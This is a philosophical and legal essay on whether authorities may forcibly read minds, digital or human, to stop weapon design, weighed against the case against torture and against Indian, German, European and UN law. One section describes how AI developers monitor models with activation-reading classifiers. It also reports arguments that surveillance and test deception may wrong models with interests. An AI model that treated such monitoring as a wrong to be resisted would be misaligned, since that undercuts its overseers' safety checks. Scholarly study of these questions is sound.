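Another difficulty is that the first five steps prove more than the inspection case needs, because they do not begin with a suspect. If the danger is that some unknown mind will design a weapon in private, the authority has to read every mind capable of it, just as everyone has to wear a freedom tag. To read only suspects, the authority would need an outward sign to identify them, but according to the fourth step there may be none until it is too late. Bostrom does mention a partial version of the Panopticon in which only people on a long list of “individuals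 of heightened concern” would wear tags. For digital minds, the list might include every mind with enough skill in biology. The authority would still have far fewer minds to read than if it read them all, and copying could reduce the number further, since reading one of a million identical copies may reveal a good deal about the others.

Pausing a suspected mind would keep its thoughts private, but someone has to decide when to restart it, and without reading it the authority may never learn whether it was innocent. If digital minds have moral claims, an innocent one might reasonably prefer a short inspection to an indefinite pause, just as an innocent person might prefer a freedom tag to prison. But a mind with that preference could consent, so the authority would not need to read it by force. The case for forced reading is strongest when the mind refuses and a pause would come too late.

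Bostrom and Shulman's principles make it hard to limit the argument to software. They hold that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. If an authority may read an emulated human brain, it needs a reason not to read a biological one once scanners are good enough. The fourth step gives part of a reason, since biological humans think more slowly and cannot simply copy out their memories. But a brilliant biologist might also do the hardest part of the work in her head.

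### Current monitoring and the welfare objection

AI companies already check their models for weapons-related content. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began running classifiers alongside Claude Opus 4, programs that examine what users ask and what the model writes, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In January 2026 the company described a newer version. Its first check takes little compute and reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, then passes suspicious exchanges to a more thorough classifier. The checks are aimed mainly at users, who may be trying to get weapons instructions from the model. People seldom discuss them in terms of the model's rights, because nobody has settled whether it has the moral status to hold any.

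*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes an attitude that helps to explain this. On this view, AI welfare seems better left to ethicists until they have worked out whether AIs matter morally, because attending to it now could delay urgent safety work. The paper disagrees, arguing that any welfare-like states in a model will affect how it behaves, whatever its moral status. If so, a company would have a practical reason to find out how its models respond to being monitored, even if it did not care about them for their own sake.

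Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that AI safety and AI welfare may conflict, because many safety practices would be ethically troubling if models turned out to have interests. These practices include surveillance and deceiving a model about its situation in order to test it, as many standard safety evaluations do.

Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a stronger version of the objection. It describes Emma, an emulated human whose developers confine her, watch her and modify her goals to make her safe. Bradley and Saad conclude that such treatment is likely to be deeply wrong if the system merits moral consideration, and that there is therefore a strong presumption against creating such systems. They accept that it may be unrealistic to avoid creating them, and that the opportunity to avoid it may not last.

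This is good advice for someone deciding whether to create Emma, but it does not settle what an authority should do if Emma already exists and may be designing a plague. It does affect who is to blame, because developers who create a mind so dangerous that somebody has to keep reading it are partly responsible for the emergency. They cannot fairly make Emma bear the whole burden of safety.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest one way to share that burden. They think society may owe misaligned AIs compensation for the restrictions it places on them for public safety, and could provide it later, once better law enforcement had made the strictest precautions unnecessary. Keeping copies of early AIs would make this possible. An authority could likewise owe compensation to every innocent mind it read by force. It would then have to keep a record of each inspection and tell the mind about it, though the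 inspector could still forget what it had read.

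## The case for protecting thought without exception

An authority that compensates people for forcibly reading their minds assumes that the reading is permissible. On one interpretation of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, freedom of thought under article 18 protects the contents of a person's mind as strictly as article 7 protects people from torture. If that interpretation is right, the number of lives at stake in the inspection case makes no legal difference.

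### Article 18 and General Comment 22

Even in an emergency, article 18 lets states restrict only the outward practice of a religion or belief. In *General comment No. 22* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee states that article 18 covers “thought on all matters”, that it does not permit “any limitations whatsoever” on thought, and that “no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts”. The Committee does not accept national security as a ground for restricting even outward religious practice, so it could hardly accept that ground for restricting thought.

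Other UN documents support this view. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), the right to hold opinions, including scientific ones, also has no exceptions. In a 2021 report to the General Assembly, Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, examined four proposed attributes of freedom of thought: freedom not to disclose one's thoughts, freedom from punishment for them, freedom from having them impermissibly altered, and surroundings in which people can think freely.

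The weak point is that the Committee bases its rule against forced disclosure on articles 18(2) and 17. Article 18(2) forbids coercion that would impair someone's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief, and an inspector could read a mind without impairing that freedom. Article 17 protects privacy only against “arbitrary or unlawful” interference, and states may suspend it in an emergency. The treaty therefore supports the ban on changing what people think more firmly than the ban on forcing them to reveal it. A defender can reply that the Committee stated the second ban without qualification, but its general comments interpret the Covenant and do not bind states. No treaty mentions digital minds, so the rule would cover them only by extension.

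### The gap in the European Convention

Article 9 of the European Convention also protects freedom of thought. It lets states limit only the manifestation of religion or belief, so lawyers treat the freedom to think and believe as absolute. But Article 15, which lists the rights no state may suspend, includes Article 3's ban on torture and leaves out Article 9. On the text alone, a European government may never limit freedom of thought in ordinary times but could suspend it in an emergency, which is the reverse of the rule for the right to life. An engineered plague would easily count as such an emergency.

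A government that tried this would still violate the Covenant, which forbids suspending article 18 and binds every member of the Council of Europe. Article 15 of the Convention would therefore rule out the suspension too, because it permits only those consistent with the state's other obligations under international law. So the gap probably makes little practical difference today, but it shows that the Convention's drafters did not protect thought as strongly as freedom from torture.

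They may have seen no need to. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* (Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the law has always assumed nobody could read or alter thoughts directly. On that assumption, governments had no such power to abuse. But the Covenant's drafters presumably assumed the same, and they still protected thought in emergencies.

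### Selvi: truth drugs, polygraphs and brain tests in India

The closest any court has come to deciding the inspection case is the Supreme Court of India's *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka*, a judgment of 5 May 2010. Three judges had to decide whether investigators could force three kinds of test on suspects and witnesses:

- In narcoanalysis, an anaesthetist injects sodium pentothal, a drug that surgeons use in higher doses for general anaesthesia. The person enters a half-conscious state, talks freely, and afterwards does not remember what he said.
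- A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure, pulse and the skin's electrical resistance during questioning. The examiner looks for signs of lying, but fear or confusion can produce the same signs.
- The Brain Electrical Activation Profile test uses electrodes on the scalp. Examiners present words, pictures or sounds connected with the crime among unrelated ones, and look for a brain wave called the P300, which indicates recognition. A bystander who saw the murder may recognise them too, as may someone who read about it in the newspaper.

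The government's lawyers argued that the tests caused no bodily harm, and that the police wanted information and did not intend to hurt anyone. They said investigators would use the results only as leads, and that better leads would help both to convict the guilty and to clear the innocent. They also described the tests as a gentler substitute for “third degree methods”, the usual Indian term for beating suspects, which they said were regrettably common. Finally, they argued that the public had a compelling interest in preventing terrorism and other organised violence, and cited the ticking bomb.

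The Supreme Court of India began with article 20(3) of the constitution, under which nobody accused of an offence can be compelled to be a witness against himself. A lower court had held that the polygraph and the brain test fell outside this rule because the subject need not say anything. The Supreme Court disagreed. Police may take fingerprints or blood by force because those are physical evidence, but all three tests convey what a person knows and so produce a kind of testimony.

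Privacy was a harder question, because Indian courts had treated it as a qualified right and let the police tap telephones under suitable legislation. The judges separated physical privacy from “the privacy of one's mental processes”. Laws on arrest and search let the police intrude on a person's body and home, but no law let them force him to reveal what he knew, and the judges thought he should still be free to choose whether to speak.

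Both arguments are weaker for a person whom the state wants only as a source of information and will never prosecute than for someone who may face charges. The judges noticed this, and held that forcing any of the tests on anyone is also cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. They relied on principles that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1988 to protect prisoners. Those principles forbid methods of questioning that impair a detainee's “capacity of decision or judgment”, and count it as ill-treatment to hold him in conditions that take away his awareness of place and time.

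Sodium pentothal plainly has these effects. The other two tests leave the subject fully conscious, and the judgment gives only one good reason for including them. In ordinary questioning, a person decides after each question whether to answer, but he loses that choice once the machine is recording his bodily responses.

This holding could matter a great deal for the inspection case, because article 3 of the European Convention and article 7 of the Covenant ban degrading treatment as absolutely as torture. If forced mind reading is degrading, those treaties rule it out whatever the stakes. The Indian judges, however, treated the international texts as persuasive and not binding, since India had signed the Convention against Torture without ratifying it. They also remarked that the right against degrading treatment “cannot be asserted in an absolute sense”.

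Their account of the suffering involved is also hard to apply to software. It includes the distress of learning later what one has revealed, and the danger that police will beat a suspect whose results confirm their suspicions. A digital mind that never found out about the reading would not feel that distress, and police could not beat it. But it would lose the choice between answering and staying silent more completely than a person attached to a polygraph does.

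### The Indian court's answer to the ticking bomb

On the question of compelling public interest, the judges said that balancing liberty against safety is ordinarily the legislature's job. They also said that courts cannot make exceptions to article 20 or to article 21, which protects life and personal liberty, because since 1978 no government has been able to suspend the enforcement of either in an emergency. But they confused non-derogable rights, which cannot be suspended, with absolute rights, which have no exceptions. Article 21 lets the state take away a person's liberty by lawful procedure, as when it imprisons a convicted thief, and the 1978 amendment did not change that. Article 20(3) is a better foundation for an absolute right because its wording contains no exceptions.

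The judgment also gives the practical reason that the tests are poorly suited to an emergency, because they need patient preparation and skilled interpretation, and a drugged person is as likely to say something false as something useful. A defender of the inspection case could set this aside, because that case assumes a reading that works in time.

The judges answered the claim that the tests would replace beatings by saying that this only exchanges one kind of police misconduct for another. But a suspect might well prefer an injection to a beating. The better reply is that nobody had shown the police would stop beating people once they had the drug. The judges came close to saying this when they warned that a damaging test result could itself lead to a beating. Alan Dershowitz's argument for torture warrants has the same form as the claim about the tests, and the same kind of reply applies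 to it.

The judges' most persuasive point was about how widely the tests would be used. The government said it would use them only for heinous crimes, but the judges thought this “rings hollow”, because the statistics and charges before them showed that investigators had used the tests with little regard to how serious the offence was. An authority that promised to read minds only to prevent extinction would have to explain why its officials would behave differently.

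### Volunteers, and what happened after 2010

The judges allowed tests on people who consent. A volunteer must have a lawyer, give his consent before a magistrate, and be tested by an independent agency such as a hospital. The results are still not admissible as evidence, because he had no conscious control over his responses, but a court may admit things that the police find by using those results. If a volunteer said while drugged where he had hidden a knife, his words would be inadmissible, but the knife could be used against him. The judges worried that police might obtain consent by promising to release a suspect or drop the charges, so a court must consider all the circumstances of the consent, not just the signature.

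Two judges of the Supreme Court of India reaffirmed the ban in *Amlesh Kumar Versus The State of Bihar* (2025). A woman had disappeared in August 2022, and her sister accused the husband and his family of beating her and demanding dowry. When the husband applied for bail, a police officer told the Patna High Court that she would have all the accused undergo narcoanalysis, along with other witnesses if necessary. The court accepted this in November 2023. The state defended the order by arguing that modern investigative techniques were “the need of the hour”.

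The Supreme Court of India set the order aside on 9 June 2025 and said that forced narcoanalysis is permissible “under no circumstances”. It also limited voluntary tests. A court may not convict someone solely on the report of such a test or on what the police find because of it, and an accused person may ask for a test but has no automatic right to one.

The rule had survived, but a High Court had ignored it thirteen years after *Selvi*, in a case with no emergency. In *Narco-Analysis and Procedural Abuse in Bail Proceedings in India*, Pachauri (2025) asks how the court could have justified defying settled law. The Supreme Court had already rebuked another High Court, in a Gujarat case, for ordering narcoanalysis, brain mapping and lie detection while deciding on bail.

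### Germany: no drugs or hypnosis, even for volunteers

German law is stricter about consent. Section 136a of the *German Code of Criminal Procedure* (1987), which applied in the Gäfgen case, protects an accused person's freedom to decide what to say. It forbids ill-treatment, exhaustion, drugs, deception, hypnosis and anything that impairs his memory or understanding, even if he agrees to the method. A court may not use a statement obtained in breach of these prohibitions, even if he wants it to (University of Tübingen teaching notes, 2025). So the truth serum that Wolfgang Daschner ordered for Magnus Gäfgen would have been illegal even if Gäfgen had agreed to take it.

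If innocent suspects could volunteer for a truth drug, the police would naturally wonder about anyone who refused, and refusing would soon become risky. Banning the drug even for volunteers protects people who want to stay silent, but it also stops innocent people who would rather be tested from proving their innocence in the way they choose, which seems odd. A similar rule for digital minds would have the same drawback, since an innocent mind could not end an indefinite pause by offering to be read.

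The list in section 136a is not exhaustive, according to notes from the University of Würzburg (2025), so courts can extend it to new techniques. In 1954 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the polygraph even for volunteers, reasoning that it would turn the accused from a participant in the proceedings into an object. In 1998 the same court dropped this objection for people who freely agree, but held that the results were worthless as evidence. It is unclear how German judges would treat a device that read memories accurately without affecting them. People could still decide what to say, but the device would reveal their memories whatever they decided.

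### Why some forced brain reading may be lawful in Europe

Ligthart and colleagues, a group of lawyers and philosophers, accept that the inner side of Article 9 is absolute but doubt that it covers most of what brain scans can currently reveal. A scan to look for a tumour, or to help estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, normally discloses nothing about the person's politics, morals or religion. The Strasbourg court has said that Article 9 protects only views with “a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance”, and it is not obvious that recognising a knife counts as a view.

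They regard lie detection and memory detection as an open question. A test may show that someone is remembering or deceiving without showing what he is thinking. European law also requires witnesses to search their memories and report truthfully what they find. If that is compatible with freedom of thought, it is not obvious why a machine that checks whether a witness recognises a face would not be. One answer is that a witness in court can refuse to testify and take the punishment, but he cannot choose whether to react to the test.

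Whatever Article 9 leaves out still falls under Article 8, the right to respect for private life. States may limit that right for certain aims, including preventing crime. The Strasbourg court has repeatedly accepted that police may take DNA from suspects by force to identify them, although the samples reveal a lot about a person's health and relatives. By analogy, some forced brain reading could be lawful too.

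The analogy is rough, because DNA does not reveal mental states. How much a brain test reveals also depends on the equipment. Electrodes can check for a single response to a single picture. A functional MRI scanner records activity across the whole brain, and somebody could later analyse the same data for signs of illness or sexual interests. Ligthart and colleagues therefore want judges to work out separate rules for each technique. They do not think Europe needs a new right to mental privacy.

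The right not to incriminate oneself offers less protection in Europe than under *Selvi*. The Strasbourg court does not apply it to material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood. On the interpretation that Ligthart and colleagues discuss, protection depends on whether investigators need the suspect's cooperation. Current lie detectors require it because he has to pay attention and respond, but doctors could scan his brain's anatomy while he was under anaesthetic. The protection therefore shrinks as the technology improves, and an authority with direct access to a digital mind's computation would need no cooperation at all. Under the Indian approach, protection depends on whether a test conveys what someone knows, so it does not shrink in this way.

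The right would not usually apply in the inspection case either, because it protects people charged with an offence. Reading every capable mind would be a preventive check on people whom nobody specifically suspects.

Sjors Ligthart, the lead author, went further in his doctoral thesis. He concluded that the Convention limits forced brain scans but does not exclude them, and that it allows some kinds of risk assessment and memory detection without the person's consent, according to Tilburg University's summary, *Forced ‘brain reading’ in criminal law not prohibited* (2021). The European Court of Human Rights had not ruled on this when he and his co-authors wrote in 2020.

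### How much can an absolute right cover?

If an absolute right to freedom of thought covered every memory, preference and passing idea, a judge would violate it by ordering a witness to say what colour a car was, and no emergency or public interest could excuse the order. Compulsory schooling and forced psychiatric treatment would probably violate it too, because both aim to change people's thoughts. No state would give up all of these practices. The more an absolute right covers, the more often it forbids something a society is unwilling to stop doing, and the stronger the pressure on courts to start making exceptions.

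Ligthart (2025), in *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?*, and the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz both conclude that an absolute freedom of thought has to be narrow, but they disagree about how to narrow it. Ligthart would limit the kinds of thought that count, mainly protecting those with a major effect on how a person lives. He points out that the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights added "thought" to "conscience" and "religion" to protect political, philosophical and scientific views. Under his approach, an intention to vote for a particular party is protected, but a preference for tea over coffee probably is not.

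Bublitz would apply Article 9 to thoughts of every kind and ask instead how serious the interference was. He argues that the Strasbourg court's phrase about cogency and seriousness comes from cases about outward behaviour. Courts have to be strict in those cases because someone who proves he is acting on a protected belief may be excused from a general law, such as conscription. An unexpressed thought needs no such exemption and usually harms nobody. Ligthart replies that Article 9 covers the manifestation of religion and belief but not of thought, so when the judges mention freedom of thought in that phrase, they must mean inner thought.

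Ligthart seems to have the better reading of the European cases, though the judges have never applied the phrase to a dispute about private thoughts. His reading fits the Covenant less well, because General Comment 22 refers to thought on all matters. It is also hard to apply in practice, because an inspector cannot know whether a thought is serious enough to be protected until he has read it. Under a rule about methods, he could know beforehand what he may not do.

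Even the narrow definition supports the case for inspection less than it might appear to. Existing brain tests look for things like recognition of a weapon, which are easy to leave outside the right. But an authority searching for a weapon design would be reading sustained scientific reasoning, and the drafters added the word “thought” partly to protect science. Even if the authority argued that a design is a plan and not a view about the world, it would have to establish what the thinker was trying to achieve, and why, to tell a weapon from a vaccine. That would probably mean reading the thinker's convictions as well.

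Despite their disagreement, Ligthart thinks Bublitz's threshold may work and suggests modelling it on the severity threshold in Article 3. Treatment too mild to reach that threshold falls under the qualified right to private life instead. In *Freedom of thought*, Ligthart and van de Pol (2025) propose three factors for drawing a similar line around the mind: the mental effects of the interference and the method that produced them, the victim's vulnerability, and the context.

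These factors can support opposite conclusions about a digital mind. A reading that it never noticed might have no mental effects, but the mind would be about as vulnerable as a victim can be, because it could not detect or resist the reading. Context is the risky factor, because if judges deciding about mind reading let it include the number of people a weapon might kill, they would be weighing the right against other interests while still calling it absolute. Under Article 3, context includes things like an atmosphere of tension during an arrest, and in *Gäfgen* the judges refused to let the kidnapped boy's life count in the police's favour.

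## Does reading a mind wrong its owner as torture does?

How strongly the law should protect thoughts depends partly on what reading them does to the thinker. Opponents of torture object that it causes severe suffering, attacks a defenceless person, gives the innocent no way to make it stop, makes people betray themselves, puts one person entirely in another's power, and corrupts the law. The moral case for banning compelled mind reading is as strong as the case for banning torture if mind reading does all of this too, but if it does little of this, it may be closer to searching a house.

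### Invasive without being painful

Of the objections to torture, suffering is the easiest for mind reading to avoid, because a reading need not hurt. But a painless procedure can still be invasive. In *Interrogational Neuroimaging in Counterterrorism*, Marks (2007) cites the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, who argued that people cannot deliberately control the activity in certain neural pathways, so a scan could make them disclose things involuntarily. Moreno thought physical coercion could therefore be “less invasive (although more frightening and injurious)” than a scan that worked. Marks also quotes Ruben Gur, a researcher on lie detection by brain scan, who said he could understand the “ethical revulsion” against a truth-telling machine, a reaction that pain does not explain.

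An authority could still make a mind suffer between readings. Luban and Newell (2020), in *Personality Disruption as Mental Torture*, argue that lawyers who studied the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects focused on a dozen or so officially listed techniques and paid too little attention to other violence, psychological stress and abusive conditions of confinement. Someone could make the same mistake about a digital mind by checking only that each reading was painless, while the authority kept the mind isolated for what felt like years. But the authority could get its information without such cruelty, whereas a torturer needs the captive to suffer.

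### The helpless suspect and the innocent one

Henry Shue objected that torture attacks someone who cannot fight back. A digital mind may be even more helpless than a prisoner. People in a scanner can spoil some measurements by moving their heads, as Ligthart and colleagues point out, but a mind that runs on the authority's computer may have no way to resist. But helplessness alone doesn't make an act wrong, so Shue's objection applies only if reading a mind harms its owner in some further way. When police search the flat of a man they have locked up, he can do nothing to stop them, yet few people would call the search an attack on him.

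Torture and mind reading differ most in what they do to the innocent. An innocent captive cannot end torture by telling the truth. In the interview *Nita Farahany on the neurotechnology already being used to convict criminals*, Farahany, a law professor at Duke, says that police in the United Arab Emirates have apparently obtained murder convictions with a brain test that detects recognition, much like the one in *Selvi*. If such a test worked perfectly, an innocent suspect's brain would show no recognition, and the police could let him go without his having to persuade anyone.

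A mind that was innocent at noon could start designing a weapon at one o'clock, so the authority may want to check it again. If a digital mind runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, the authority would have to read it every ten minutes to check it once a week by the mind's own sense of time. These inspections could continue for as long as the mind exists, even if it is innocent and passes every one.

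### Bypassing the will

David Sussman thinks torture is distinctively wrong because it makes the captive urge himself to give in to the torturer. Reading a mind does not require the captive's help. If an authority copied a rebel's memories, the rebel would have betrayed nobody and would have no reason to feel ashamed. Some prisoners would surely prefer this to breaking under torture.

However, a torturer has to change the captive's decision not to talk, and some captives hold out. Someone who reads a mind can ignore that decision. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024), a Judicature interview about her book, Farahany describes this as technology that can “bypass the conscious person”. She adds that people constantly filter what they reveal. A man trying to overcome a racial prejudice may have an ugly first reaction to a stranger and then reject it. Reading his brain would reveal that reaction,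 although he disowns it and would never have expressed it.

The usual explanations of the right to silence do not account for what is wrong with reading a suspect's mind. One is that the right spares guilty suspects an impossible choice between confessing, lying under oath and being punished for refusing to answer. A brain scan does not force that choice on anyone. Yet *The Right to Silence Protects Mental Control* (2010) observes that people commonly feel police may not extract incriminating thoughts from a suspect's head. In *The Right to Silence as Protecting Mental Control*, Fox (2009) concludes that the right protects a person's control over his own mind.

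Sean Kevin Thompson made a similar distinction in a legal assessment that Boing Boing (2005) summarised. He thought American interrogators could lawfully scan foreign detainees for signs of deception while they spoke voluntarily, but could not extract information from a detainee who did not consent. On this view, suspects should still be able to stay silent, even if scanning means they can no longer lie successfully.

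Taking that power from someone wrongs them, though probably less than using agony to force them to work against themselves. Many people who condemn the threat against Magnus Gäfgen would be much less troubled by a scan that revealed only where he had put the boy.

### Power over a mind that someone can copy

David Luban argues that a torturer uses suffering to show the victim that he is totally subordinate. A secret reading can't show the victim this, because he doesn't know it is happening. But the authority's power over a digital mind could exceed any torturer's, because it could pause the mind, copy it, and restart the copy as often as it liked. If one question failed, it could delete that copy and try another question on a new one. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological vulnerabilities, which an attacker could then exploit in every other copy.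 An authority that only reads a mind does none of this, but the mind may have no way to check that it is only being read.

Mind reading could also affect people whose minds nobody ever reads. Stanford Law School's *Orwell’s Last Fortress of Freedom* warns that we may try to “censor even our thoughts” if we know others can see them. This matters because thinking involves following arguments that may turn out to be wrong. Wallace-Wolf argues in *Think Again* (2021) that people have a moral interest in believing and intending whatever seems warranted to them, even when they are mistaken. A digital mind that works on vaccines might avoid thinking about how a virus kills, in case an inspector misunderstood.

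### Thought crime

Jeremy Waldron fears that legal torture would undermine the principle that the law does not rule by brutality. Reading a mind painlessly is not brutal, so it would threaten that principle less directly. It is a greater danger to another principle, that the state may not punish people merely for their thoughts. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen defended this principle partly by arguing that such offences “could never be proved”, but an authority that could read minds could prove them.

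Mendlow (2018), in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?*, argues that the usual justifications already fail. A firm intention to kill, for instance, can be as dangerous as reckless driving. He offers a different argument:

1. The state may punish a type of wrongdoing only if it may, in principle, use force to stop it simply because it is wrong. Police may remove a bomb-maker from his laboratory, for example.
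2. To stop a thought by force, the state would have to manipulate the thinker's mind, perhaps with a drug.
3. People have a right of mental integrity, which forbids such manipulation when the only reason for it is that the thought is wrong.
4. The state therefore may not punish thoughts.

Brennan-Marquez (2019), in *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish*, disputes the first step. The paper accepts that the powers to punish and to control are connected, but Brennan-Marquez thinks Mendlow has the connection backwards.

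Even if Mendlow is right, his argument gives a suspect little protection against mind reading. He defends a right against direct and forcible *manipulation*, and he allows the state to question, watch and follow someone who intends to commit a crime. An authority that copied a mind without changing it might not infringe this right. Mendlow also thinks the right can give way to public necessity. He presumes that police who are too far from a terrorist to handcuff him may disrupt his intention with a stun grenade, since the alternative is to shoot him. Mendlow would even accept, in principle, detaining someone for a thought if nothing less could protect the public, though he doubts that any state could show this.

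His argument does limit what the authority may do afterwards. If the authority found a plan for a weapon in a digital mind, it could stop the mind from carrying out the plan but could not punish it for thinking of it. Mendlow (2020), in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, adds that even when someone has committed a crime, the state should punish the action and not the accompanying mental state as a separate wrong.

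Mendlow borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher R.A. Duff between intentions, which need outward action to complete them, and thoughts such as fantasies, which do not. He considers punishing intentions much easier to justify. The distinction is harder to apply to a digital mind, because a weapon design can be complete, and already dangerous, before anyone acts on it.

### What separates a mind from a diary

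American police can get a warrant to search a suspect's house, have a doctor take his blood, or read his diary. Like a mind, a diary contains private thoughts, so the privacy of thoughts cannot by itself explain why a mind should be off limits.

Brookings' *Could the Government Get a Search Warrant for Your Thoughts?* asks whether prosecutors with a warrant could force a suspect to undergo a brain scan. The UCLA copy of the article says they “surely ought” not to, but admits that the law makes this hard to establish. American law, like India's, separates physical evidence from testimony, and a scan has features of both. Courts already struggle with simpler cases. CAFE's *The Thumb, the Thought, and the Fifth* reports that judges have had to decide whether forcing a suspect to unlock a phone with his thumb reveals the “contents of his mind”, since it may show that he controls the phone.

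To replace the division between physical evidence and testimony, Farahany (2012), in *Incriminating Thoughts*, proposed a spectrum with four categories:

- identifying evidence, such as a person's physical traits;
- automatic evidence, which the body or brain produces without conscious thought;
- memorialized evidence, such as photographs, papers and memories;
- uttered evidence, which includes answers that someone gives silently.

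This puts a memory in the same category as a diary. But one reason to treat them differently is that a diarist chooses to write things down and can burn the diary, while nobody can choose to have no memories. Farahany's article *Searching Secrets* suggests a related reason, that the law should consider who created information as well as where it was kept. By that standard, a digital mind would have a strong claim to keep its original ideas secret, even an original design for a weapon.

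The more important difference is that a person can still think in private while the police search his house. He can consider what they will find and whether to call a lawyer. If they could follow his thoughts as he had them, he could not decide how to respond without their knowing. Retrieving one stored memory is therefore fairly similar to reading a diary, but monitoring someone's thinking is much more intrusive than any ordinary search.

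Farahany makes a similar distinction in the *Judicature* interview. She considers mental privacy a “relative right”, which society may balance against other interests. Freedom of thought, in her view, is absolute but much narrower, and protects what someone is literally thinking or seeing in his mind from interception, manipulation and punishment. This distinction might let an authority read a finished weapon design from a digital mind's memory but not one the mind was still working out, even though the unfinished design might be easier to stop.

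Farahany also says that one person's cognitive liberty, her term for self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, does not come at another's expense. That is plausible when the threat is a company collecting data from headphones, but false in the inspection case, where keeping one mind private could lead to most people's deaths.

The diary comparison has another problem when applied to digital minds. Police can search a person's body, home and papers without reading his mind, but a digital mind's letters, notes and memories might all be files on one computer. A warrant for the whole computer would leave nothing private, but if the law exempted everything that belonged to the mind, the police might have nothing left to search.

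Shen (2013), in *Neuroscience, Mental Privacy, and the Law*, warns against a “mental privacy panic” and stresses the limits of brain scanners. This is a useful corrective for human suspects but less reassuring for a digital mind, because an authority with access to that mind's complete computation would start with far more information than any scanner provides.

### Three ways to limit the intrusion

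Bostrom and Shulman's forgetting inspector would stop officials from learning a mind's other secrets or using them later, and might make people less afraid of their own thoughts. But the mind would still be helpless, have no say, and lose its privacy during the inspection. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI could conceivably violate someone's privacy “merely by thinking”, for instance by working out his inner thoughts from his public behaviour. If so, the inspector violates the mind's privacy even though it later forgets what it read.

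Forgetting also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the inspector wrongly reported a weapon, it could not explain why, and the accused mind would have to submit to another reading to clear its name. It may also be hard to know whether to trust the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with AIs that enforce treaties, where one side might hide a flaw in the program that the other cannot detect. They propose letting the less sophisticated side design the program and the more sophisticated side check it. Representatives of the minds facing inspection could likewise design the inspector, if they were capable of building one.

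An inspector could instead read only content related to weapons. Drug-sniffing dogs work roughly like this. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the US Supreme Court allowed police to use one during a lawful traffic stop, partly because the dog reveals only whether there are drugs. A forgetting inspector is more like an officer who reads the whole diary and then loses his memory. A program that recognised only the signs of weapon design would leave the rest of the mind private, which would greatly reduce the authority's domination. But the mind still could not refuse, and somebody else would decide what counted as a weapon. Programs can also be used for purposes they weren't meant for. In the *Judicature* interview, the former judge Paul Grimm mentions one that was meant to help courts assess defendants awaiting trial, but that a Wisconsin court later used in sentencing.

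Digital minds could also consent in advance to being read, perhaps in return for access to a biology laboratory. Genuine consent removes the objection that the authority bypasses the mind's will, because the mind has already agreed to the reading. The mind is still helpless while it is being read, but patients accept the same helplessness when they agree to an operation.

But a developer could build minds that always consent. Bostrom and Shulman warn about such "engineered" consent, and about one unusually compliant mind copying itself until it forms an exploited underclass. Even an ordinary mind might have no real choice if nobody would run it unless it agreed. Farahany criticises companies that treat using their product as agreement, and wants them to get explicit consent for every use of brain data. She cites a case where Chile's Supreme Court required a neurotechnology company to have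 a former senator's explicit consent before using his brain data for research. Blanket consent to all future inspections would not meet that standard. If a mind could withdraw its consent, a guilty one would do so before it was inspected.

### How much of the case against torture applies

Someone who thinks mind reading is as bad as torture can argue that torturers use pain only to gain access to a mind whose owner has refused it, and that an authority that can read minds gets that access more completely. Someone who thinks mind reading is much less serious can answer that inflicting pain is most of what makes torture wrong. If mind reading causes no agony or collapse, and the innocent are released quickly, it looks like an unusually intrusive search.

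The second view is more convincing for a single, limited reading, and the first becomes stronger as the authority's access grows.

| Objection to torture | Does it apply to compelled mind reading? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severe suffering | Not at all, if the reading is painless | The reader does not need the suspect to suffer |
| Attack on the defenceless | In part | The suspect is helpless, but a reading may not be an attack |
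| No way out for the innocent | Not at all, if the reading is accurate | It clears an innocent suspect, though the authority may return |
| Forced self-betrayal | In part | The suspect does not have to collude, but has no say |
| Total domination | In full | The authority can read, pause and copy the mind at will |
| Damage to the law's character | In part | Reading is not brutal, but it makes thought crimes provable |

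How much a reading dominates someone depends heavily on its scope. The Frankfurt police would have wronged Gäfgen far less by reading only his memory of where he left Jakob than by torturing him, and arguably less than they did by threatening to torture him. But if they had kept a copy of his whole mind to question in later investigations, they would have had more power over him than any torturer has ever had over a prisoner, even if Gäfgen himself never felt anything.

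## How sure could anyone be that this is the emergency?

People who agree on how badly mind reading wrongs someone can still disagree about how much evidence an authority needs before doing it. The six stipulations of the inspection case remove all doubt, as they do in the ticking-bomb case, but real officials would have to estimate whether there was a weapon, whether they had the right mind and whether reading it would help. Opponents of torture have long made this objection to the ticking-bomb argument. It also applies to mind reading, though it is a stronger objection to the number of readings than to any single one.

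### What an interrogator would have to know

Shue argued in *Torture in Dreamland* (2006) that the ticking-bomb case is unrealistic because it includes facts that no real official has. Hall says a real official would instead have a prisoner who might know something that might stop a bomb that might exist. Luban lists eight things that interrogators would need to know, including that the prisoner cannot hold out or mislead them until the bomb goes off, and that the torture will not kill him or knock him out first. Luban also examined three supposed real-life examples and found them disputed at best and urban legends at worst.

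Alan Dershowitz supported torture warrants partly by citing a 1995 al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven American airliners, which police in the Philippines are said to have stopped by torturing a suspect. Mayerfeld points out that the man admitted the plot after sixty-seven days of torture, and that computer files the police had seized when they arrested him also revealed it. Sixty-seven days is far longer than a ticking-bomb case would allow.

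Success stories also mislead people about what the interrogators knew. If a tortured man reveals a plot, he was obviously guilty, and people easily assume the interrogators were sure of his guilt beforehand. Mayerfeld thinks they were probably just as sure about other prisoners who had nothing to tell. He cites an estimate by Darius Rejali, a political scientist who studies torture, that in the Battle of Algiers the French tortured at least fifteen innocent people for every member of the Algerian independence movement.

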